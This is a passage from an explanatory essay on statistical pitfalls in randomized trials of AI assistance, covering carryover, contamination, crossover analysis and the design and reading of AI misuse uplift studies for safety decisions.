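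Another assumption is that assignment affects results only through a person's own AI use. Learning from colleagues violates it. Suppose aided participants share tips that raise the scores of controls who don't use AI by 2 points. The control average becomes 59.4, the difference shrinks to 4.6, and dividing by 0.6 gives 7.7 instead of 10. Researchers can't detect this error from the record of AI use, which is unchanged.

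The correction can also fail when controls use AI occasionally. In the earlier skill-loss example where every control used AI for a fifth of their tasks, the trial measured 3.36 points instead of the true 3. The difference in use was 0.8, so the correction gives 3.36/0.8 = 4.2, which is even further from the true value. Dividing by the difference in use corrects for dilution, but it increases the error when the estimate is already too large.

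### Discouraged and competitive controls

Being refused AI can affect controls even if they never use it. Some become discouraged and try less, which *Principles and Guidelines* lists as "resentful demoralization". Others work harder to prove that they don't need AI, which is known as "compensatory rivalry". In the example above, if discouragement lowered every control's score by 2 points, the corrected estimate would be 13.3 instead of 10.

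Asking both arms the same questions about effort and frustration helps show how controls react to going without AI. Controls in the laboratory trial became more convinced between the second and eighth weeks that AI would have helped them, yet both arms reported similar effort and frustration. Promising controls access after the trial may reduce resentment, and *Principles and Guidelines* recommends it as a matter of fairness. Any delayed test of unaided skill should come before controls get access, while there is still a group that has gone without AI.

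### People who used AI before the trial

Even controls who follow every rule may not work like people who have never had AI. More than 80% of students at Contractor and Reyes's college already used AI, so their trial varied access among people who were mostly familiar with it. When nearly everyone has used the AI under test, the control arm consists of people who have just lost it. The trial then measures the effect of taking AI away, τ − λ, as in the earlier outage examples.

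Over a long trial, controls may regain habits they had lost, which would bring the result closer to τ, but they will keep any lasting knowledge they gained from using AI. The effect of taking AI away is useful to a company thinking of cancelling its subscription, but it can mislead a company that has never had AI. If some developers refuse to join such a trial, the result is narrowed further, to people willing to work without AI.

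A radiologist who writes emails with a chatbot may never have used software that circles nodules, so researchers should ask participants which AI tools they have used, for which tasks, for how many hours and since when. They should also ask how recently participants did similar work without AI. Account histories are better evidence than memory where participants will share them.

Questions about participants' AI experience, like an unaided pretest, belong before randomization, and *Principles and Guidelines* advises randomizing separately within groups that have similar experience. But the questions can reveal what the trial is about. Contractor and Reyes advertised "a study on learning" without mentioning AI, and asked about students' AI habits only at the end, when having or lacking AI in the trial could have affected their answers. Researchers could ask earlier without drawing much attention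 to AI by mixing these questions with others about search engines and spellcheckers.

Hong and colleagues evened out participants' experience by giving everyone four hours of training in language models before randomization. The examples were generic, so the training probably taught controls little about the laboratory tasks. But it meant nobody in the control arm was entirely new to AI.

Researchers can report results separately for light and heavy users, but the comparison doesn't show the effect of earlier use. If withdrawing AI lowers daily users' scores by 12 points and occasional users' scores by 4, daily use may have made people dependent, or people may have become daily users because AI suited their work. Researchers also can't extend the trend to people who have never used AI, because those people may be unusual in other ways.

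The conclusion should state how much experience participants had with AI and how long the unaided arm went without it. "AI raises accuracy by 10 points" might become "among radiologists who had used the software weekly for a year, those who kept it were 10 points more accurate over the next two months than those who lost it".

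## Testing for carryover and correcting the analysis

Carryover can bias a trial even when every participant follows the rules. Analysts can easily check the data for it, but in a trial of ordinary size these checks will usually miss carryover large enough to change the conclusion.

### Checks on the trial's own data

In a task-level trial, the analyst can start by plotting unaided results in the order people did the tasks, with one line for people who have had AI on more than half of their tasks so far and another for people who have had it on less than half. If using AI makes unaided work worse, the heavier users' line should drop below the other. If both lines fall together, the cause could be tiredness or harder cases, but carryover is also possible because both groups have used AI by then.

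Some unaided results come from participants who have not used the AI yet, so their own AI use cannot have affected those results. If a fair coin decides whether each task is done with the AI, half of the participants do their first task unaided, a quarter do their first two tasks unaided, and so on. There are therefore few such results, an average of one per person.

A regression uses all the results. It fits the straight-line formula from earlier, in which *z* is 1 for an aided task and 0 for an unaided one, and *e* is the share of the person's earlier tasks done with AI:

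result = a + δz + λe + (Δ − λ)ze

The coefficient on *e* estimates λ. The analyst should add terms for task order, since practice and tiredness also change results over time. Coin tosses determine both *e* and *z*, so differences in ability cannot systematically produce a link between earlier AI use and later results.

The share of aided tasks may be the wrong measure of exposure. In one of Raji and Liu's models, a judge's trust depends on how often the score has been visibly wrong. An analyst who suspects that trust works this way can replace *e* with the share of earlier tasks on which the person saw the AI make a mistake.

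The analyst can also run a *randomization test*. A computer redraws the random assignments for earlier tasks thousands of times, each time recalculating their link with later results. If the real link is no stronger than most of the simulated ones, there is no clear sign of carryover. The test avoids assumptions about how results vary, but it does not make a small trial more informative.

### Why a null result is weak evidence

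When a trial gives people AI on half of their tasks, they end up with similar exposure. After 25 tasks, a person's share of aided work has a standard deviation of √(0.25/25), or 0.1, and about three quarters of participants have had AI on 40% to 60% of their tasks. If constant AI use would lower unaided accuracy by 6 points, someone whose exposure is one standard deviation above average scores only 0.6 points lower than the average participant. But the average participant has lost 3 points, which makes the AI look 3 points better than it should. The regression can barely detect this loss because almost everyone shares it.

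The median task-level trial in Wang and Baiocchi's review had 27.5 participants, each making about 51 decisions. If people get about 60% of unaided tasks right, the margin of error for λ in such a trial is about ±24 points, according to a rough calculation that treats all results as independent. The trial would detect a true 6-point loss about 8% of the time, compared with a false alarm rate of 5% at the usual threshold. Detecting the loss 80% of the time would require more than 900 participants.

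Even this calculation is optimistic if skill fades slowly. About half of the information on λ comes from tasks 2 to 6, when the share of aided work still varies widely. A person who had AI on their only previous task counts as 100% exposed, although one task has probably changed them very little. If skill instead drops after a few aided tasks and then stays low, nearly everyone soon reaches the full loss, and later results are almost unrelated to exposure. Giving people different shares of AI use, as described earlier, makes the test much more sensitive.

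### A judge and the previous day's cases

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran a randomization test of this kind on the Dane County trial, in which a judge saw risk scores in every second case. They tested whether the judge decided differently when more of the previous hearing day's cases had come with a score. With 1,891 cases from 274 hearing days, they analysed the decisions from every second day and redrew the assignments on the days in between. They found no sign that earlier scores affected later decisions (p = 0.71).

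Imai and colleagues then simulated how large an effect the test could detect. It reached 80% power only when a day with scores in every case, compared with a day without any, multiplied the odds of a harsher decision the next day by about 2.7. The judge required cash bail in about 25% of cases, and an effect of that size would raise the rate to about 48%. Imai and colleagues therefore advise caution in interpreting the null result.

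The test also leaves some kinds of carryover unexamined. Imai and colleagues did not know the order of cases within a day, so they could not check whether one case affected the next. They also estimated one effect for decisions with and without a score combined, so if earlier scores made the judge harsher in one group and more lenient in the other, the two changes could cancel out.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis of the same trial, assumes that earlier scores do not influence the judge and cites this test as consistent with that assumption. To make the assumption more credible, it uses only each arrestee's first case. This prevents an arrestee's earlier case from affecting a later one, but the judge can still remember other arrestees' scores.

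### Testing a crossover before choosing the analysis

In a crossover, the analyst can add up each person's results from the two periods. Everyone has one aided and one unaided period, so without carryover the two groups should have the same average total. In the notation used earlier, the total is 2a + δ + λ + π for the group that had AI first and 2a + δ + π for the other group, a difference of λ.

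This check compares different people, whereas the main analysis compares each person with themselves, so the check is much less precise. If a person's two results have a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error for λ is nearly five times the margin for the AI's effect. A trial that measures the AI's effect to within 2 points can measure λ only to within about 9.5 points.

Statisticians used to analyse crossover trials with a *two-stage procedure*. They first tested for carryover, usually at a lenient 10% significance threshold. If they found it, they compared the groups using only the first period, which carryover cannot affect. Otherwise, they used both periods. In 1989 the statistician Peter Freeman showed that this procedure produces too many false positives.

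*Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each, in which the treatments did not differ and there was no carryover. The ordinary crossover analysis found a significant treatment effect in 50 of the trials, as expected at the 5% level. The two-stage procedure found one in 91 of the trials. Its carryover test gave a false positive in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the first-period comparison that followed was also significant.

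The two errors tend to occur together because the same unlucky randomization can cause both. Suppose an AI tool is useless, but by chance the radiologists who start with it are 4 points more accurate than the others. Their two-period total is 8 points higher, which looks like carryover. The analyst therefore discards the second period and finds that the AI group did 4 points better in the first, which looks like a benefit. If the analyst had kept both periods and compared each radiologist with themselves, the estimate would correctly have been zero.

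Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, still encountered the procedure more than 30 years after Freeman's paper and argued again that nobody should use it. His earlier article says that "Statistical manipulation is not the cure for carry-over" and so advises researchers to use what they know about the treatment to decide whether a crossover is suitable.

In trials of AI assistance, carryover (λ) can be larger than the treatment effect (δ), because a person can learn from an AI, or lose skill by using it, even if it barely improves the task at hand. In the discussion below Senn's article, the statistician Andy Grieve argues that carryover is very unlikely to be larger than the treatment effect, which makes sense when carryover is what remains of a drug's effect.

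An early crossover trial of computer assistance shows how an analyst can sometimes limit the possible bias without a powerful test. In *Protocol-based computer reminders*, McDonald (1976) gave nine physicians automatic prompts, such as one to check the potassium level of a patient taking a diuretic. Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* reports that one group had the reminders for about two months while the other worked without them, and then the groups switched. The physicians acted on 51% of 327 events with reminders and 22% of 385 events without them.

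The order of the two periods had no significant overall effect. That is plausible if, as McDonald concluded, many of the errors came from the limits of human attention rather than correctable deficiencies, since prompts that only remind physicians may have little lasting effect. But with nine physicians, the test could have detected only strong carryover.

The size of the difference is more convincing. If the groups were equal and nothing else changed between periods, the 29-point difference equals δ − λ/2. Learning would mean that the reminders' immediate effect was larger than 29 points, and dependence on the reminders would mean it was smaller. In the most extreme case of dependence, physicians who had lost their reminders would have acted on no events and those who had not yet had them would have acted on 44%, which gives the observed average of 22%. Then λ would be −44 points and δ would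 still be 7 points. So under those assumptions, the reminders helped on first use, however much carryover there was.

### Comparisons with people who never had the AI

Researchers can learn more by comparing the unaided work of people who have used the AI with that of people who never have. The chatbot trial in *Directional AI Advice* did this by randomly assigning 117 physicians to have access to the chatbot for some of their patients and 62 to have it for none. It found no spillover to prescriptions, tests or return visits for the first group's other patients.

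But the physicians' exposure was low. Half of the exposed physicians' patients in the trial were offered the chatbot, and only 17.1% of those used it, so chatbot users accounted for about one in 12 of these visits. If seeing only chatbot users would lower a physician's prescribing to other patients by 10 points, then on the straight-line assumption the experiment would produce a fall of less than 1 point. That is smaller than the margin of error for the comparison, which is about 1.1 points by a simple calculation and larger after allowing for physicians' different prescribing habits. The unexposed physicians may also have met patients who used other AI tools. They estimated that 16.2% of their patients had used AI before the visit, while exposed physicians estimated 25.2%. The experiment is good evidence against large spillover at this level of use, but it cannot show what would happen if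 most patients consulted a chatbot.

Software outages can provide a similar comparison without a planned experiment. *The Economics of Generative AI*, an article from the National Bureau of Economic Research, describes customer-support workers whose AI system suggested replies. When the system failed, workers who had been using it still outperformed those who had never had it, which suggests a positive λ. Their advantage was larger after longer exposure, as one would expect if they were learning. It was also larger among workers who had followed the suggestions more closely, but that is weaker evidence because workers chose how closely to follow them.

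Managers decided who got the AI and when, so the workers who got it may already have differed from the others. Comparing workers with their own earlier performance removes fixed differences in ability, but workers also improve with experience. Those who never had the AI went from resolving about 1.8 chats an hour to about 2.5 over 8 to 10 months, so a fair comparison has to account for time in the job.

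*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a trial that measured something close to unaided work without taking the AI away. The trial, at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, randomly assigned 57 clinicians to a tool that checked their notes during a visit and marked each part green, yellow or red, with red for the most serious problems. For the 49 clinicians in the control group, the tool ran silently and recorded what it would have shown. Clinicians write their first entry before the tool comments on it, so the first check shows what they do before they get advice.

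At the start, at least one part of the notes was red on its first check in 45% of visits in the AI group. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the control group stayed at 45–50%. The final gap of 10 to 15 points suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. The decline also appeared in the checks on patient history alone, which suggests it wasn't only due to history alerts improving the diagnosis later in the same visit.

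The AI may not account for all of the improvement. Penda also coached clinicians in the AI group and showed them how they ranked on leaving red alerts unresolved. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the tool would mark green. Independent physicians found fewer errors in history, diagnosis and treatment when the tool's final mark was green than when it was red, so the marks did reflect quality in those areas, but there was no such pattern for the choice of tests. Because clinicians knew the tool would check their entries, their first entries may differ from what they would write without it.

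Penda was right to randomize clinicians instead of visits. If each clinician had used the tool in half of their visits, then under the straight-line assumption, red first checks would have fallen by roughly 5 to 7 points in the unaided visits too, making the tool seem less useful than it was.

### Reporting a range of results

Most trials cannot estimate λ precisely enough to correct for it, but researchers can show how the result changes under different assumptions. This is called a *sensitivity analysis*. For a task-level trial with AI on half the tasks, the global effect τ is the measured difference plus half of (Δ + λ). If the trial measured a benefit of 6 points, τ would be:

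| Skilling effect, λ | If Δ = −4 | If Δ = 0 | If Δ = +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| −3 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| +3 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 9.5 |

The benefit disappears only if Δ and λ add up to −12 or less, and readers can judge whether that is likely. The trial's ordinary margin of error still applies to every number in the table. If that margin is ±3 points, the top left result ranges from −2 to 4, so the AI might do harm.

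Researchers should choose the values of λ before seeing the results, based on a pilot or studies of similar work. The trial's own estimate of λ is usually too uncertain to use as a correction. If its margin is ±24 points, the correction could move the estimate of τ by 12 points in either direction. In a crossover, the same approach gives δ as the measured difference plus λ/2. In a person-level trial whose participants are new to the AI, the main correction is for noncompliance.

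Researchers should also choose the main analysis in advance and keep it whatever the carryover test shows, to avoid repeating the mistake of the two-stage procedure. They should specify in the plan how they will measure earlier exposure. An analyst could use the share of aided tasks, their number or only the most recent task, and could test either accuracy or speed. These options allow six tests, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 26%. The report should give the estimate of λ with its confidence interval, because "no significant carryover" could describe an interval from −20 to 28 points.

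Researchers should measure unaided work before anyone in the trial gets the AI and report this baseline beside the unaided results from the trial itself. If the Polish colonoscopy study had reported only the concurrent control, readers could not have seen that AI might have lowered detection. If the baseline and the control match, there may have been no carryover, or a loss of skill may have cancelled out the gains from practice. If they differ, a group that never gets the AI, measured at the same two times, can help show whether AI use was the cause.

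## Designing and reading uplift studies

Most of the trials described so far help someone decide whether to buy or keep a tool. Uplift studies also inform decisions about whether an AI model is safe to release. Some measure whether a model makes it easier for people without training to do dangerous work, such as developing a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Others measure how much AI speeds up skilled work, including AI research itself, because faster research could produce dangerous models before anyone has prepared for them.

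Of the 16 studies Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, six were about biology, and seven were meant at least partly to assess worst-case misuse. AI companies act on such results. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal trials with novices were one reason it gave Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation than earlier models. They add that some previous uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

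### How contamination changes a safety decision

Suppose a developer will add safeguards if its model at least doubles novices' success at a dangerous task. Novices who have never had AI succeed 10% of the time and novices with the model succeed 24% of the time, so the developer should add them. But in the trial, each novice has the model for half of the tasks and learns from it. If constant use would raise unaided success to 18%, and the gain is proportional to use, novices in the trial succeed 14% of the time without the model. The measured ratio is then 24 to 14, or about 1.7, so the developer adds no safeguards. The more the model teaches novices, the more a trial like this understates its risk.

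Skill loss has the opposite effect. Suppose a company's AI researchers who have never used AI need 9 hours for a piece of work without it and 5 hours with it, so AI makes them 1.8 times as fast. After a year of relying on AI, they need 11 hours without it and still 5 hours with it. A trial that randomizes their tasks at that point finds a speed-up of 2.2 times. If the company has promised to take extra precautions once AI doubles the speed of its research, it will take those precautions too early.

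The 2.2 still correctly measures how much the company's present staff would slow down if they lost the AI. Selection can also hide part of a speed-up, as in METR's second trial, where developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. A speed-up figure for AI research therefore needs a description of who did the unaided work and which tasks they were willing to submit.

### Knowledge that outlasts access

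In most trials, what people still know after losing the AI is a nuisance that researchers try to remove with a washout, but in a misuse study it is part of the harm. If the developer in the first example detects a dangerous user and closes the account, that person's chance of success falls from 24% to 18%, so the ban removes only 6 of the 14 percentage points that the model added. A trial that reports only the 24% success rate with the model and the 10% rate without it doesn't measure how well bans work.

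Researchers can end the trial with the unaided test described earlier, which estimates λ, the skilling effect, by comparing people who have just lost access to the model with people who never had it. A second test some months later would measure how much of that effect lasts. Both tests should use harmless tasks that need similar skills, since practicing the harmful ones would itself be a risk.

Researchers also have to decide whether participants may keep their notes and saved answers. Taking them away would make sense in a study of learning, but a person planning harm would keep them. A misuse study that removes them therefore measures only what participants remember and makes bans look more effective than they are.

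### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 is the largest public test of whether AI helps novices with practical biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of the 153 participants had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 controls (6.6%). The P value was as high as 0.759 because the test was one-sided, for a benefit of AI only, and the AI arm did slightly worse.

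Each person stayed in one arm, so no control had used the trial's AI on an earlier task. During sessions, separate rooms, firewalls on supplied devices and a block on messaging kept controls from using AI or getting advice. But each session lasted only four hours, and nobody could check whether participants studied at home or controls used AI during the rest of the day, though neither was allowed. Both arms also attended the same morning and afternoon sessions, so participants could have shared what they had learned as they left.

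Contamination of this kind would hide uplift, but it probably doesn't explain the result. Suppose AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, and 11 of the 76 controls got its full benefit, rather than just the 4 who admitted some use. The control group's success rate would then have been 6.9%, and the AI arm's would still have been about 1.75 times as high.

Chance matters more in the trial by Hong and colleagues, who had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the controls' actual success rate, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The AI arm's success rate was 0.79 times that of the controls, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial did not find a doubling, but a developer worried about an effect of that size could not rule it out from these results.

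Other results from the trial lean towards a modest benefit. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues devised an analysis that combined all five tasks, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). They last assessed participants on the final day of the trial, when the AI arm still had its models, so they could not estimate what those participants could have done after losing access.

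The result is weak evidence about models available at the end of 2026. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one task. Before any practical work, participants had to make a plan, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI arm as getting a key part of the plan right. The reanalysis found that only 29 had a workable plan, and 12 of those completed the task. The models in the study made mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues say 2026 models no longer make, and they coped less well with badly written questions.

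The practical work was therefore not the only obstacle. Twelve of the 29 workable plans succeeded, a rate of 41%. If all 56 plans had been workable, the same 12 successes would have been a rate of 21%. If all 60 people who requested materials had planned correctly and succeeded at the 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task. That estimate is probably too high, because those who recognized good advice may also have been better in the laboratory. But it suggests how much the result of such a trial could change if only the model improved.

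The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests, so people using the public versions might have got less help. Active Site describes its result as a "snapshot" of mid-2025 and wants to repeat the trial regularly.

### Biology problems on a screen

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on computer-based problems. Novices answered about 5% correctly with the internet alone and more than 17% with both the internet and AI. They describe this as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.4.

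Contamination is a more serious possibility here. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between aided and unaided tasks over two months, so nearly all their unaided work came straight after aided work. Zhang and colleagues do not list carryover among the study's limitations. The measured uplift would have been too low if participants learned from the models, and too high if they put less effort into tasks without them.

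With scores this low, a small amount of carryover changes the ratio a lot. If novices who had never used the models would have scored 3%, the ratio would be 5.7 instead of 3.4. If they would have scored 8%, it would be 2.1. The difference in percentage points changes less, from 12 to 14 in the first case and to 9 in the second, so readers should look at both the ratio and the difference.

The other 47 participants provide a partial check, because each was assigned to one condition and typically did a single task, leaving little room for carryover from the study itself. On one coding task, participants with AI scored 78% on average and controls scored 17%. On another long task, the two groups did about equally well, perhaps because everyone had received the most important research paper at the start. So carryover cannot account for the gap on the coding task, the largest in the study, although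 it may have distorted the overall figure.

On most tests where a comparison was available, the best model working alone outscored the novices who were using models. The novices could have improved just by learning when to trust the answers. If they learn this, the habituation effect Δ will be positive, and a trial with inexperienced users will underestimate how much the same model could help them a year later.

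### Changing models and moving baselines

One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that people responsible for safety often want to know what would happen if a company released a model and the public spent several years getting better at using it. A trial run this month measures how well people use it now. Another interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and perhaps a good deal after six months of practice. A study that gives novices one afternoon with a model therefore estimates something close to the immediate effect δ, but the decision may depend on the global effect τ.

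The model can also change during the trial. A researcher planning a cybersecurity study told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing requests it used to accept, under the same name. Of the nine problems interviewees raised, Paskov and colleagues class only this one as native to language models, with little or no precedent in older trials. If everyone in the aided arm gets the new version at once, the comparison with controls remains fair, but it estimates the effect of a changing system. In Active Site's trial, for example, the AI arm received one new model about two weeks before the end and another four days before the end. If only some participants have the new version, the aided arm contains two different treatments.

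A model update can also look like carryover. If a crossover trial has no carryover but the model improves between the two periods, the group that has AI second gets the better model and a higher two-period total. On the check described earlier, this looks as if AI use had damaged the other group's unaided work. In a trial with staggered starts, an update that reaches everyone causes less trouble, because the comparisons are between people working at the same time. Interviewees suggested that developers guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study.

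In longer and more realistic studies, the model has more time to change and participants have more opportunity to share what they have learned. Short, supervised studies avoid much of this but resemble real use less. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a trade-off that no single study can eliminate, and recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs.

As freely available models improve, a developer might compare its new model with one of them instead of with the internet alone. This comparison measures what one more release adds to the models people can already get, but a series of such comparisons can hide a large total change. If novices succeed 10% of the time without AI, and each of four successive models adds 5 percentage points, every developer can truthfully report a small gain over the previous model while the success rate triples to 30%. One interviewee called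 this the "boiling frog" problem. Keeping an arm with the internet alone, or repeating the same tasks every year, would reveal the total change.

### What a study should report

Readers often can't tell which of these problems apply. An interviewee complained that the documents companies publish with their models may not specify whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether the task was a multiple-choice test or a planning exercise.

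*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a sentence template that requires writers to state most of this. It has slots for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect size with its interval, the comparison, the study length and the limits on generalizing. For Active Site's trial, the sentence might be: "Among people with very little laboratory experience, eight weeks' access to mid-2025 AI models without safety classifiers changed completion of three core tasks by −1.4 percentage points compared with the internet alone (risk ratio 0.79, interval 0.24 to 2.62), and extending this to newer models requires new evidence."

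Several of the 33 guidelines apply directly to contamination. Researchers should define in advance what counts as following the assignment, for instance using the assigned AI on more than 80% of tasks, and check it with logs or recordings rather than memory. They should test whether the result depends on learning, task order or changes to the AI during the study. They should also use the same instruments in both arms to check for loss of skill and over-reliance, and discuss these harms in the main results. According to the guidelines, such harms may appear only after long use or once the tool is removed. In a misuse study, testing participants after removal would also detect dangerous knowledge they had kept.

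The guidelines recommend requiring a P value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before claiming a new effect of AI. This stricter standard protects buyers from exaggerated benefits, but in safety work it also makes a real danger easier to miss. A developer that wants to show its model is safe should instead use an equivalence test, which the guidelines also mention for small or null effects. The developer states beforehand how much uplift would matter, then checks whether the data rule out that much. Active Site's main result would fail such a test if the threshold were a doubling.

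The guidelines' developers acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research. A study could satisfy most of them and still compare AI-assisted work with work by people who had just lost access to the AI, so readers have to do some of the checking themselves.

### Reading an invented result

Suppose a company publishes the following trial. Sixty novices each attempted 20 computer-security exercises, and a coin toss decided for each exercise whether they could use the company's new model. They solved 30% of the exercises with it and 24% without it, a difference of 6 points with an interval from 1 to 11. The company's policy requires stronger safeguards if a model adds 10 points or more to what novices can do with the internet alone, and the company concludes that this model adds less than that.

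The interval doesn't rule out the amount that matters, because its upper end is 11. Even if the rest of the trial were sound, the company would have needed about 95 novices to bring the upper end down to 10.

Suppose screen recordings show that participants used a chatbot as good as the company's model on a quarter of the unaided exercises, and that these were of ordinary difficulty. Their success rate on those exercises would be 30%, the same as with the company's model, so the rate on the rest must have been 22% to give an average of 24%. The difference between aided and unaided work would then be 8 points rather than 6.

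Almost all participants had used the model before they worked without it, because the trial randomized exercises rather than people. Correcting for this requires an estimate of λ. Suppose a separate pilot found that constant use of the model raises later unaided success by 8 points. Counting the exercises on which they broke the rules, participants had AI on 62.5% of all exercises, so their unaided success rose by 5 points, assuming the gain is proportional to use. Novices who had never used the model would therefore have solved 17% of the exercises, which makes the corrected difference 13 points.

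If constant use of the model would raise aided success by 4 points over first use, participants had gained 2.5 of those points through practice and would gain the other 1.5 with full access.

| Correction added | Solved without the model | Solved with the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as published | 24% | 30% | 6 points |
| AI use on unaided exercises | 22% | 30% | 8 points |
| Learning from earlier AI use | 17% | 30% | 13 points |
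| More practice with the model | 17% | 31.5% | 14.5 points |

The answer about earlier use has the largest effect. If the pilot had instead found that constant use lowers unaided success by 8 points, never-exposed novices would have solved 27%, and the final difference would be 4.5 points. The published figures would still be 30% and 24%, but the policy would require stronger safeguards in only one of the two cases.

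If the pilot's estimate of λ is 8 ± 6 points, that uncertainty alone puts the corrected uplift anywhere from about 11 to 18 points, and the trial's own margin of error widens the range further. The corrected figure does not prove that the model is above the threshold, but the company can no longer use the published figure as evidence that the model is below it.

The meaning of the 17% depends on what AI the novices had used before the trial. If they had used chatbots every day for a year, it is a reasonable baseline for what today's public could do with the new model, but the wrong baseline for a policy that refers to people who have never had AI. The reader can't tell from this trial whether the uplift for those people would be larger or smaller.

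If λ is 8 points, a user whose account has been closed would solve 25% of the exercises, compared with 31.5% with the model and 17% without ever having had it. Closing the account would remove 6.5 points of the 14.5-point gain. If the company relies on bans to contain misuse, this number may matter more than the headline result, and the company should measure it directly by testing former users after a realistic delay.

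Finally, the measured uplift depends on which version of the model people used and which filters were on. If the company tested an early version and then improved it, the uplift from the released model is probably higher. If it tested the model with its filters off and will release it with them on, the uplift may be lower, provided that users can't get around them. When both are true, the company can't tell from the original trial how far the two changes offset each other, so it would have to repeat at least part of the trial with the model it intends to release.
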